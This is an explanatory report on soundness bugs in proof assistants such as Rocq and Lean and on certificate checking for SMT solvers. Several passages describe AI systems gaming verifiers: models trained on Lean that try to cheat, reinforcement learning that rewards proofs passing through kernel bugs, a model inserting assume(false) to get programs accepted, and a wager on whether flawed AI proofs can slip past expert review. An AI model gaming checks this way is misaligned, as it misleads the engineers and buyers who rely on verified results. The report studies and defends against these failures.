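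Universes guard against a different kind of circularity. In set theory, Russell's paradox arises from the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Type theory has similar paradoxes if a type of all types contains itself. Rocq therefore arranges types in levels, called universes, and each type of types belongs to a higher level than its members. For every definition, the kernel records constraints such as "level i is below level j" and checks that they don't form a circle.

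The seven universe bugs mostly involved lost constraints. The one that lasted longest came with a feature, added in May 2006, that lets one definition work at several levels. The feature didn't collect all the constraints on its parameters, and the developers fixed this only in August 2019. A few months later, they found another way to lose constraints through the same feature. Thirteen years of use had not exposed the first problem, which is a further reason to doubt the SAMS certification's argument from hours of use.

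Modules make it easier to lose a constraint. A module is a bundle of definitions, and it can take another module as a parameter. The kernel must then check that the supplied module provides what the first one requires. Rocq versions 8.2 to 8.4 made this check but did not save the resulting universe constraints in the compiled file. One file could require level i to be below level j, another could require the reverse, and Rocq would never check the two requirements together. Enrico Tassi discovered this by running coqchk on a large mathematical library. In versions 8.11 to 8.18.0, the kernel accepted anything in place of a built-in operation that a module required.

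A more recent module bug came from storing the same setting in two places. Users can switch off the universe check inside a module, and it should come back on when the module ends. According to VulnCheck, Rocq restored the main setting but not a copy that the kernel used. If a user queried the setting, Rocq reported that the check was on, but the kernel still accepted circular levels. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) dates the public record of this bug to 24 August. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed it on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

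Six bugs on the list were still unfixed in version 8.20. Two affect the command that lists a theorem's assumptions. In one, Rocq copies part of a module into another definition and loses the record that someone had switched off the universe check. The theorem then appears to depend on nothing unusual, though coqchk rejects the file, according to VulnCheck. The other four are two memory errors in the fast evaluators, a problem with names that refer to the same object, and a gap in coqchk.

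### Machinery below the logic

A kernel can check every logical condition correctly and still accept a false theorem if the software it runs on fails. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped round after a few billion references, as the brake controller's 16-bit command did in the first section.

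On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this bug to make the runtime free an object that the kernel still needed. Other data could then take its place, so the kernel would read something different from what it had checked. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, showed that this could lead to a proof of False. In version 4.34.0, a counter that overflows freezes, so the runtime never frees the object, which wastes a little memory.

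Lean can also depend on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with integers of any size. If GMP returns the wrong product of two numbers, the kernel accepts a false equation. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can cause unsound results in rare cases, so Lean 4.34.0 does not build with them by default. HOL Light's kernel avoids this risk because it has no built-in arithmetic.

Rocq's list also contains several bugs of this type. For example, some operations on built-in arrays and floating-point numbers in versions 8.13 and 8.14.0 could corrupt memory badly enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Memory corruption often crashes the program, so people tend to notice it when it happens by accident, but someone who deliberately constructs the input can avoid the crash.

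### Lean's releases in the summer of 2026

Lean's kernel received more soundness fixes in eight weeks than Rocq's usually receives in several years:

| Release | Date in 2026 | New soundness fixes | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | 1 | Temporary variables could remain in opaque declarations |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | 1 | The kernel did not check some arguments of nested types |
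| 4.33.0 | 10 August | 3 | Name clashes, a module fault, and types not recognised as possible statements |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September | 3 | Order-dependent comparison, a missing check on statements, and the reference counter |

The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 list 12 kernel changes. Five are soundness fixes, though two of those had already appeared in the July releases. The table leaves out a sixth change, which closed a "possible" soundness issue. The other six made the kernel more robust or fixed minor faults.

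One of the three new fixes in 4.33.0 concerned the difference between data and proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, you can prove that some number is less than 2 by using either 0 or 1, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If a program could read the number back out of the proof, it would follow that 0 = 1. The kernel must therefore recognise every type that might turn out to be a statement and restrict what programs can extract from its proofs, but before 4.33.0 it missed some of these types.

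The July bug in nested types also produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. One of the September bugs affected the separate checker nanoda too.

None of the eight bugs appears easy to trigger by accident. Those fixed in 4.32.1 and 4.32.2 required a malicious program that passed the kernel input Lean's ordinary front end would not produce. According to the release notes for 4.34.0, the three bugs fixed in that version require deliberately constructed input. The notes for 4.33.0 are less explicit, but they don't describe a way to trigger a bug from ordinary source code either.

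This matters more to a company that accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI system rewarded for finishing them, than to one that checks only its own engineers' work. The Lean project recommends checking untrusted proofs with a tool called comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof. Comparator would have stopped the bug in Lean 4.32.1, but not the one in 4.32.2 or the failure to recognise statements.

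Several older bugs in other systems, by contrast, needed no special access:

| What it took to trigger the bug | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary source code | Isabelle's circular definitions, HOL88's unbound variables, Rocq's function that passed itself to another |
| Ordinary source code, using a fast evaluator | Rocq's type with more than 256 alternatives, Lean's random byte, Isabelle's polymorphism fault |
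| An unsafe setting somewhere in the source | Rocq's universe check that stayed off |
| A hostile program or specially constructed input | Lean's fixes in 4.32.1, 4.32.2 and 4.34.0 |

A bug that source code can trigger may still be unlikely to occur by chance. Few engineers would accidentally define a truth value by the size of a type that contains it. The wrong multiplication on 32-bit computers was a more practical danger because an ordinary calculation could trigger it. Rocq's developers rated its risk as critical.

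### Comparing the records

Rocq's list averages two to three fixed bugs a year over about 20 years, from version 8.0 in 2004 to version 8.20 in 2024. Lean had eight in eight weeks, but this higher rate does not mean that Lean is less reliable.

The most obvious difference is that people were searching harder. OpenAI's models found all three bugs in Lean 4.34.0, and AI had a part in both July discoveries. Lean had also become the main language for AI-generated mathematics, so there was more reason to attack its kernel. When researchers examined Rocq in the same way, they quickly found new bugs there too. The bugs fixed after a new search method is introduced are mostly old ones, and fixing them improves the kernel.

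The two projects also count bugs differently. Rocq's list includes faults in its fast evaluators and in library axioms, whereas the Lean project treats a disagreement between compiled code and logic, like the one behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as a problem outside the kernel. Without the rows for evaluators, library axioms and other bugs, Rocq's total falls from 49 to 21, which is a fairer comparison with Lean's eight, though those eight still include one bug in the runtime.

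Isabelle and the HOL systems have no public list of bugs as detailed as Rocq's. A short record may mean that a system has few bugs, that few people have looked for them, or that nobody wrote them down. HOL Light has far fewer users than Lean, so its good reputation is weaker evidence of soundness than its small kernel is.

At least 12 of Rocq's bugs were in its termination check, and several of Lean's were in its built-in treatment of new types. A HOL kernel has neither feature, which supports Paulson's case for a small kernel. But his own system, Isabelle, accepted circular definitions for years even though its basic rules of inference were sound, because overloading made circularity much harder to check for.

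## How likely is a prover bug to spoil a real proof?

Every major proof assistant has had soundness bugs, but very few people have come across a real result that such a bug ruined. Paulson has made this point several times. In 2012, in the mailing-list thread that Schmalz started, he wrote that he had never seen a piece of work "spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover". He had seen many fail because the model was unrealistic, an axiom was wrong or the proved property was irrelevant. Four years later, in a message that Carneiro (2016) quotes in *Talk on Formal Verification*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine-checked proof of a theorem that turned out to be false.

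Carneiro replied that this can't be literally true, because people usually demonstrate a prover bug by proving a contradiction, which is a false theorem. But he agreed with the main point, and he knew of no major result that a prover bug had left subtly wrong.

Paulson accepts that provers may still have bugs, but claims that such bugs have done little damage. In a 2018 message that appears in Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, he called it naive to assume that none remain, and in July 2026 he wrote that "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up the next day. The studies of verified software described earlier are consistent with his claim about damage, since none of their 26 faults came from the core of a prover.

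### What the record leaves out

The obvious weakness of this argument is that a spoilt proof looks like any other. If nobody notices it, it never enters the record.

Fixing a prover bug partly checks existing proofs, because the maintainers of large libraries rerun their proofs with new releases and would probably notice if one that had relied on the bug now failed. The record is therefore fairly good evidence about old bugs and maintained proofs, but poor evidence about bugs that nobody has found yet, or about a proof that a company ran once for a certificate and then filed away.

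The record also depends on what people count as a prover bug. Paulson said in 2018 that the circular definitions Isabelle used to accept were not his idea of a soundness bug, because users should take responsibility for their definitions. That is reasonable to ask of a careful person, but it offers no protection if a program writes the definitions and nobody reads them.

### Why an honest mistake rarely meets a bug

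Suppose an engineer tries to prove that the brake clamp always returns a value between 0 and max, but forgets to assume that max is at least zero. The claim is then false. When x is negative, the program returns 0, so she has to show that 0 ≤ max, which she can't do without the missing assumption. She could get past this step only if a kernel bug happened to accept it. Most of the bugs in the previous section required something much stranger, which nothing in a proof about braking would lead her to write. She is far more likely to notice the missing assumption.

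Harrison used similar reasoning in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), where he used HOL Light to prove a theorem about its own kernel. A bug could in principle have produced that theorem, but he thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen anywhere else would affect this particular proof.

This reasoning assumes that the person writing the proof wants it to be valid. Mark Adams, the author of the prover HOL Zero, questioned that assumption in the 2012 thread. By his account, formal proof was then largely confined to universities and a few specialist companies. He expected that if it became a big business, companies would outsource it to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit bugs. He said he could prove False in HOL Light with about five lines of ML and leave no trace in the prover's state. For HOL Zero, he paid $100 to anyone who found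 a new vulnerability. Wenzel answered that some of the holes Adams had listed would be easy to close in Isabelle if they mattered in practice, but that there were more important things to do.

### Searches that keep whatever passes

An automated search can do what Adams feared without anyone intending it. The search produces candidate proofs, submits each to the prover and keeps one that passes. It cannot distinguish a valid proof from one that passes because of a bug. If the claim is false, no valid proof exists, so any proof the search returns must exploit a bug.

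Suppose that one attempt in a million at proving a false claim meets a bug. The chance that at least one of n attempts does so is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^n:

| Attempts | Chance of a false proof |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A person might try ten approaches and then start to doubt the claim. An automated search may simply continue.

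A buyer of verified software would want to know what fraction of accepted proofs are false. Suppose one program in ten has a defect that makes its correctness claim false, and the search finds a proof for 90% of the sound programs. With ten attempts per program, about one accepted proof in 800,000 is for a defective program. With a million attempts per program, about one in 14 is.

Nobody has measured the real rate, so these numbers show only how the risk grows. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. A million similar attempts may never trigger a bug, in which case the risk is much lower. But the risk can be higher if the system learns from its successes. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Accepted Lean proofs are convenient to reward because a computer can check them. If an attempt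 succeeds through a bug, training will make similar attempts more common.

De Moura has said that AI systems trained on Lean sometimes try to cheat. They may not need a kernel bug to do so, because a Lean file can change what its own commands mean, including the command that declares a theorem. The text on the screen may therefore not be what Lean processes.

### Looking for contradictions on purpose

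In March 2026, Tristan Stérin tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could find soundness bugs. With hints from experts, the model searched for proofs of False and found seven in Rocq, two in the separate Lean checker nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel.

The experiment showed that a publicly available model could find bugs that Rocq's users had missed, at least with expert help. It did not measure how often a model would run into such a bug while trying to prove something else. The experiment found no bugs in Lean's kernel, but that result was less reassuring than it looked, because Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs that summer.

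OpenAI's models found three of the eight bugs. According to the notes to Lean (2026) version 4.33.1, an OpenAI agent went on to build two different exploits for the bug in which the kernel's answers depended on the order of its comparisons. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding a weakness, because it requires turning the weakness into a proof of False.

Some discoveries took less effort. Trail of Bits came across the bug behind its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, de Moura said that AI systems are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs" and that this would keep happening (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

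*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a public wager from September 2026, raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of these bugs by accident, while cheating in training on other proofs. The notes to Lean version 4.34.0 attribute all three to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that OpenAI was looking for them. If so, these finds are evidence that AI can find such bugs, but not that ordinary proof searches do.

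The Collatz disproof was also deliberate. Ramana Kumar produced it with AI assistance and, according to the wager, used it "cheekily" to help launch his company. It is still the closest thing to a counterexample to Paulson's claim, because it was a public, machine-checked but invalid proof of a famous statement.

### Would an expert notice?

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* was written by Max, who has worked in formal methods and cybersecurity, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Lean's comparator tool and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. A proof would count if it exploited a bug or had a subtly wrong specification.

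Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. Max is betting that a proof that exploits one will get past the experts. He thinks a lot of money is going into training models on formal proofs, and that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat.

Thomas is betting against it because he thinks exploits are hard to hide. Lean has many ways to inspect a proof, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail elsewhere. For example, if someone writes the malformed type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel. Thomas worries mainly about volume, because he thinks people can audit a small exploit in a small file quite well, but AI systems can write 100 million lines, and a small exploit is much harder to find in a file that size.

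Thomas's argument is convincing for famous theorems but less so for safety proofs. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts suspicion because it is sensational. Everyone expects a proof that a brake command stays within range to succeed, so they have less reason to look for a trick in it. The proof may also be confidential, in which case the Lean community will never see it.

### When AI writes the proofs about real software

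AI systems have begun to write proofs about the kind of software discussed earlier. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on seL4's existing proofs, keeping it small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Another model explained what each step in those proofs achieves, which gave about 200,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues kept the proofs of the test theorems out of the training data. They then gave the trained model each test theorem, along with the relevant definitions and earlier results, and asked for a complete Isabelle proof.

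The model proved 341 of 660 important seL4 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4. A proof counted as a success if Isabelle accepted it without errors and it left no gaps.

People had already proved all of these theorems, so there was little danger of the model proving a false one. The danger is greater in the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind, which includes updating the proofs as seL4 changes. A change to the code can make an old theorem false, and the search would then be for a proof of a false theorem. The model writes an explanation beside each step to help people inspect its work, but Isabelle checks only the proof, so the explanation could be wrong.

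*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a single, much longer proof about CertiCoq, a compiler that translates Rocq programs into C or WebAssembly. One of its stages rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. Nobody had proved this stage correct, and an earlier attempt by hand had stalled because the proof was complicated and time was short.

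Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proof in about 96 hours. The proof is about 7,800 lines of Rocq and covers programs that terminate. Its template was the proof of a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months. People guided the work and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof. This is one completed proof, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

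Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven proofs of False in Rocq for Stérin. So the same model can write a long, useful proof in Rocq and, when asked, find ways to make Rocq accept a contradiction. It appears to have behaved well in the CertiCoq project. When the part of the older technique that deals with programs that run forever did not carry over to the new stage, Claude proved a counterexample. That was the honest response to a false claim, but we can't tell from one example how a model would behave if its training rewarded only accepted proofs.

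Paraskevopoulou hopes for software with guarantees that don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The author doesn't matter if the kernel is sound, but does if the kernel has a bug, because a person who understands the argument is unlikely to trigger the bug and a search that makes millions of attempts is more likely to.

Who writes the proof also affects whether any person understands it. When engineers wrote the SAMS proofs by hand, somebody had to work out why each braking zone was large enough, so a false claim had to get past both that person and Isabelle. If an AI writes the proof and nobody reads it, only the prover checks it. People should still review the specification, but a correct specification doesn't help if the prover has accepted a false proof that the program meets it.

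### Finding bugs also removes them

But searching for contradictions makes the prover sounder, provided that the searcher reports what it finds. Lean's developers have fixed reported bugs quickly. Kumar published his Collatz disproof on July 25, and on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to excerpts from de Moura's account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The notes to version 4.34.0 describe the fixes for OpenAI's three bugs, which had already reached users on August 21 in version 4.33.1.

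One of the changes goes beyond the reported bugs by making Lean's kernel check the recursion principles it generates for new types, which it used to add unchecked. This should catch any future bug that makes the two parts of such a principle inconsistent with each other.

The earlier calculation also shows how much public searching helps. Suppose outsiders make ten million attempts to break a prover and report every bug they find. A company then makes a million attempts to prove a false claim. A bug that turns up once in a million attempts has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving the public search. A much rarer bug would probably survive, but the company would be unlikely to find it. The risk is highest for a bug that turns up about once in ten million attempts, and the chance that it survives and the company finds it is still only about 3.5%. Without the public search, a bug could be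 common enough to make a false proof almost certain.

That limit applies to each bug separately, so a prover with many bugs carries more risk. It also assumes that the public search covers the same possible bugs as the company's. Stérin's search missed bugs in Lean's kernel that others found within months, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if a stronger model becomes available soon afterwards. New features can also bring new bugs. And an AI system that learns an exploit in private training may keep using it without anyone outside knowing there is a bug to fix.

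A company can look for such exploits itself by mixing statements it knows to be false into the work it gives its proof-writing system. If the prover accepts a proof of one of them, there is a fault in either the prover or the way the company uses it.

Users also remain exposed to a prover bug until they install the fix. Fedora released packages that fixed Rocq's universe-check bug about six weeks after the bug was publicly recorded. A manufacturer that keeps the same prover version throughout a long project could go years without a fix, while anyone who reads the release notes can learn how to exploit the old version. Rerunning the finished proofs on a current version before the product ships would remove most of that risk, at least for reported bugs.

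## How can the answers of automated solvers be checked?

Proof assistants have a kernel, but much industrial verification relies on SMT solvers, which are large programs without one. SPARK, which NVIDIA chose for some of its firmware, uses such solvers, as do Dafny and Verus, which programmers use to prove their code correct as they write it. If the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, these tools accept a faulty program. To guard against this, a solver can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

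### From a program to a formula

Because a solver searches for a counterexample, the formula it receives from a verification tool describes a failure of the program. For the brake clamp from the first section and the requirement that its result lie between 0 and max, the formula looks like this in SMT-LIB, the input language that most SMT solvers share:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const max Int)
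(declare-const r Int)
(assert (<= 0 max))
(assert (= r (ite (< x 0) 0 (ite (> x max) max x))))
(assert (not (and (<= 0 r) (<= r max))))
(check-sat)
```

`ite` means "if, then, else", so the fifth line contains the whole function. The line before it is the assumption that max is at least zero, and the line after it is the claim that the result is out of range. The answer "unsat" means that no values of x, max and r satisfy all three lines, so the clamp never returns a value outside the range. If the answer were "sat", the solver would also give values for which the result is out of range.

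If the assumptions contradict one another, no values satisfy them, and the solver answers "unsat" whatever the program does. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) mentions an AI model that learned to get its programs accepted by inserting the command `assume(false)`.

When a program changes a variable, the tool gives each new value its own name, so that "add the change to the command" becomes the equation c1 = c0 + d. For a loop, the programmer supplies an invariant, and the tool produces one formula to check that the invariant holds at the start and another to check that every cycle preserves it.

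Errors can occur in the translation or in the solver. If a translator treated 16-bit integers as unlimited, the solver would give a correct answer about the wrong program. Verus translates Rust code into formulas in several stages, and accepts a function if the solver Z3 returns "unsat" for every formula. Philipp knew of three bugs in the early stages of a Verus version from October 2026. Each made Verus accept a false statement in an ordinary program, although Z3 worked correctly.

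The dangerous error for a solver is a wrong "unsat", because it is a false proof and the answer comes with nothing to inspect. A "sat" answer comes with values that anyone can check by substituting them into the formula, so a wrong one mostly wastes an engineer's time.

### How often solvers are wrong

In early 2019, there was little reason to doubt the main solvers, according to Winterer (2024), in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*. He and his colleagues then began testing them with formulas whose answers they knew in advance. They took two formulas that can both be true, such as these:

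- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

They added a new variable, z = x + y, and replaced one x with z − y and one y with z − x:

- x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

One way to test a solver is to combine formulas that are known to be satisfiable. Any values that satisfy the original formulas also satisfy the combined one, so a solver that returns "unsat" is wrong. A later method swaps operators in formulas at random and compares the results of different solvers.

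In the five years to July 2024, they found 483 wrong-answer bugs, 395 in Z3 and 88 in cvc5 and its predecessor CVC4. 286 of them affected the solvers in their default settings. Other researchers have continued the search. *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas. Zhukov (2026), in *CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers*, built a service that tests solvers automatically as their developers change them. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) applied one method to 21 languages, including SMT-LIB.

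| Campaign | Extent | Bugs in Z3 and cvc5 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterer | Five years | 1,825 | 483 |
| *Once4All* | About 10 million formulas | 43 | 4 |
| Zhukov | 90 days | 42 | 12 |
| *Typed Template Fuzzing* | Six months | 37 | Not counted |

Most of the other bugs in these campaigns were crashes. Three bugs that *Once4All* found in Z3 were more than six years old, and Winterer and Su (2024) found a wrong-answer bug in cvc5's real arithmetic that had gone unnoticed for over 18 months.

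Winterer counts 483 wrong-answer bugs in solvers, far more than the 49 bugs on Rocq's list, but the comparison makes solvers look worse than they are. Any formula can serve as a test for a solver, and a second solver can supply the expected answer, so computers can run millions of tests automatically. The solver count also includes both wrong "sat" and wrong "unsat" answers. *Typed Template Fuzzing* gives an example of a wrong "sat", in which Z3 reported that 12 = b·(a/0.57936) has a solution in whole numbers. It has none, because a·b would have to be 6.95232. An error like that could make a correct program fail verification, but could not make a faulty one pass.

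Wrong "unsat" answers still occur. In November 2026, Philipp reported one in Z3's default configuration. The formula requires that a set B contain 0, that it have no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the union of B with itself have four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies the formula, but Z3 answered "unsat". Verus never produces formulas about finite sets, so this bug could not affect it. Verification tools often use only a small part of a solver's language, which reduces their exposure to such bugs but doesn't remove it.

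### A certificate for four clauses

The simplest certificates come from SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables. Consider four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

If a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, so a must be true. But then clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, so no values satisfy all four clauses. Each step uses unit propagation, the rule that if every part of a clause but one is false, the remaining part must be true.

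A certificate in the LRAT format records this argument in two lines, with 1 for a, 2 for b, a minus sign for "not", and 0 as an end marker:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists only of a, and gives clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and gives clauses 5, 3 and 4 as the reason. A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true, so an empty clause can never be true, and deriving one proves "unsat".

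To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. It looks up clause 1, finds that only b is left, and sets b to true. It then looks up clause 2 and finds that both parts are false. This is a contradiction, so it accepts clause 5. If it had found two undecided parts in clause 1, it would have rejected the certificate.

The checker makes no choices, while the solver must choose which variable to try first, which conclusions to keep and when to abandon a line of search, possibly millions of times on a large problem. It uses elaborate methods to make these choices quickly. A bug in those methods can slow the solver or lead to a bad certificate, which a correct checker will reject.

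The DRAT format leaves out the reasons. The same certificate would contain only the clause a and the empty clause, and the checker would have to search for the clauses that lead to each contradiction. DRAT certificates are therefore easier for solvers to write but harder to check. Tools such as drat-trim can convert them to LRAT.

Both formats also allow a step that does not follow from the earlier clauses, provided it cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable c as an abbreviation for "a and b". The certificate can also list clauses to delete, so that the checker doesn't run out of memory.

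### The cost of checking, and bugs in checkers

Certificates can be very large. Philipp tested checkers on 206 of them, totaling 21 gigabytes, and the largest was 4.6 gigabytes. The tests showed that a proof of correctness need not make a checker slow. AI agents wrote Philipp's own checker in Rust and proved it correct with Verus. On the larger certificates, it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker when both used a single thread, and took 38% of that checker's time when it used eight.

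Unverified checkers have bugs too, even though their task is simple. The program lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause without any justification, so it can accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8 and can find a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

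A valid certificate can also be for the wrong problem. An SMT-LIB file may add assumptions and later withdraw them. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver, ignored the withdrawals. It answered "unsat" because of a withdrawn assumption, and his verified checker accepted the certificate, which was a correct proof about the formula Sundance had actually solved. A checker must therefore read the original problem rather than rely on the solver's version of it.

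### Certificates with arithmetic

An SMT certificate must also justify steps about numbers. Suppose a formula contains these three conditions:

- 2x + 3y ≤ 12
- x ≥ 3
- y ≥ 3

To show that the three conditions conflict, the solver can list the multipliers 1, 2 and 3. The checker multiplies the second condition by 2 and the third by 3, then adds them to get 2x + 3y ≥ 15, which contradicts the first condition. Finding suitable multipliers for thousands of conditions is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

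SMT proofs also include steps about equality, arrays, whole-number division or statements about all values of a variable, so their formats are much more complicated than LRAT. *Alethe* (2021) presents a general format for SMT solvers. A proof in this format lists assumptions and steps, each with the name of a rule, and ends with the empty clause. Cvc5 also has its own format, which follows its internal reasoning more closely and has over 660 rules. According to cvc5's *Proof format* documentation, this format treats some operators differently from the SMT-LIB standard. This is another place where a certificate could differ from the original problem.

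For a long time, such certificates were difficult to produce. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* explains that developers often had to disable important solving techniques to get a proof, and that the proof steps were too coarse to check easily. The paper's redesign of the solver cvc5 covered more techniques, with a slowdown that the paper calls acceptable.

One way to check an SMT certificate is to rebuild it inside a proof assistant. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates a Lean statement into SMT-LIB, sends it to cvc5, and turns the certificate into an ordinary Lean proof. The tool supported about 200 of cvc5's rules. If it can't rebuild a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove. It was slower than unverified checkers, but generally by less than a factor of ten.

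Because Lean's kernel checks a proof of the original statement, Lean-SMT protects against errors in the translation as well as in the solver. For example, SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one member, but Lean allows empty types. The statement "if everything of this type is red, then something of this type is red" is therefore always true in SMT-LIB but not in Lean. If cvc5's proof assumes that the type has a member and Lean can't establish this, Lean-SMT fails to rebuild the proof.

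Verus has no such kernel, so Philipp added certificates to the existing process. He had AI agents modify Z3 to write a certificate for each "unsat" answer. Any step that Z3 can't yet justify appears as a gap, which the checkers always reject. A separate program turned formulas about fixed-width integers into SAT problems with LRAT certificates. All 3,726 formulas from 20 programs passed the checks.

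Checking took 1,345 seconds in total, including the check of the last stage of Verus's translation, while Verus had needed 1,405 seconds. For one large program, however, checking took seven times as long as the original verification. All the programs came from Philipp's own project, so the result doesn't show how much other Verus code the method would cover. The method doesn't check the earlier stages of the translation, where the three Verus bugs were, so those stages must still be trusted.

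Certificates also make it less important who wrote the solver. Janota (2026) had the AI agent Claude Code write an SMT solver for formulas about equality and unspecified functions, building on an existing SAT solver. It solved 7,468 test problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. It also writes Lean proofs for its "unsat" answers. If a proof passes Lean's kernel, nobody needs to read the AI-written code to trust the answer. Producing the proofs was the hardest part, and according to *LLM2SMT* (2026), proof production still failed on some problems.

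### Keel, a verified checker inside Linux

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A built-in verifier first checks that they are safe. It tracks the range of each number separately, so it rejects some safe programs.

Suppose a program writes n bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes up to 800 − n more after them. The second write can't go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the write's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

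BCF, a research system that requires a modified version of Linux, addresses this with certificates. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it produces a formula that describes the failure. Cvc5, running outside the core of Linux, looks for a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and a checker inside the core examines the proof. The certificate for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It mainly shows that n + (800 − n) = 800, so the second write ends at byte 800 at the latest, which contradicts the supposed failure.

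BCF's checker had about 5,000 lines of C and no proof of correctness. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, tried to formalise it in Lean and found 13 bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 |
| Wrong rules | 6 |
| Missing checks on the input to a rule | 4 |
| Memory errors | 2 |

For certain algebra and rewriting steps, the checker accepted whatever equation the certificate contained. These made up 7.2% of the steps in the certificates from BCF's own evaluation. Valid certificates used them too, so the bug caused no visible failures in normal use.

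When a is positive, one of the wrong rules replaces the comparison y·a < x·a with y < x. This is correct for ordinary numbers but not for numbers that can overflow. With signed 8-bit numbers, if y is 64, a is 2 and x is 0, the product 64·2 wraps round to −128. The comparison −128 < 0 is true, but 64 < 0 is false, so the rule treats a true statement and a false one as equivalent. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts for any formula. They also loaded forged certificates into a running system, which accepted them.

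Keel is their replacement. They wrote a checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. They then wrote a C version and proved that it accepts nothing the Lean version would reject, never corrupts memory, and uses time and memory in proportion to the size of its input. Without the limits on time and memory, an attacker could submit a certificate that keeps the system busy. The proofs about the C version are about 65,000 lines long. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the checker and the proofs, and Lean checked the proofs.

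Keel gave the same verdicts as BCF's checker on 1,588 files of real eBPF programs. It was 1.3 times as fast overall and used slightly more memory. It also processed 64 million altered certificates without crashing. The trusted base still includes the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, and the Linux verifier that produces the formula. If the verifier's formula describes the wrong failure, the proof Keel checks can be valid without showing that the program is safe.

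### Algebra about moving cars

KeYmaera X, the proof assistant used in the Autoware study, has a small kernel for reasoning about programs and motion. It sends the remaining questions about real numbers to an outside algebra system such as Mathematica and accepts the answers without a proof, so the algebra system is part of the trusted base.

Certificates can remove that dependence for some questions. In the earlier example of two braking cars, the ego car started 5 m/s faster and braked harder by 4 m/s². If the initial gap is 4 m, the gap after t seconds is 2t² − 5t + 4 while both cars are moving. To prove that this is never zero, an algebra program can provide another way to write it:

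2t² − 5t + 4 = 2(t − 1.25)² + 0.875

A square is never negative, so the gap is always at least 0.875 m. To check the equation, the proof assistant only has to multiply out the right-hand side, regardless of how the algebra program found it. With more variables, such certificates can become very large or hard to find. Another option is a procedure that proves every step inside the proof assistant, but the one in HOL Light appeared unable to handle Rizaldi's eight variables.

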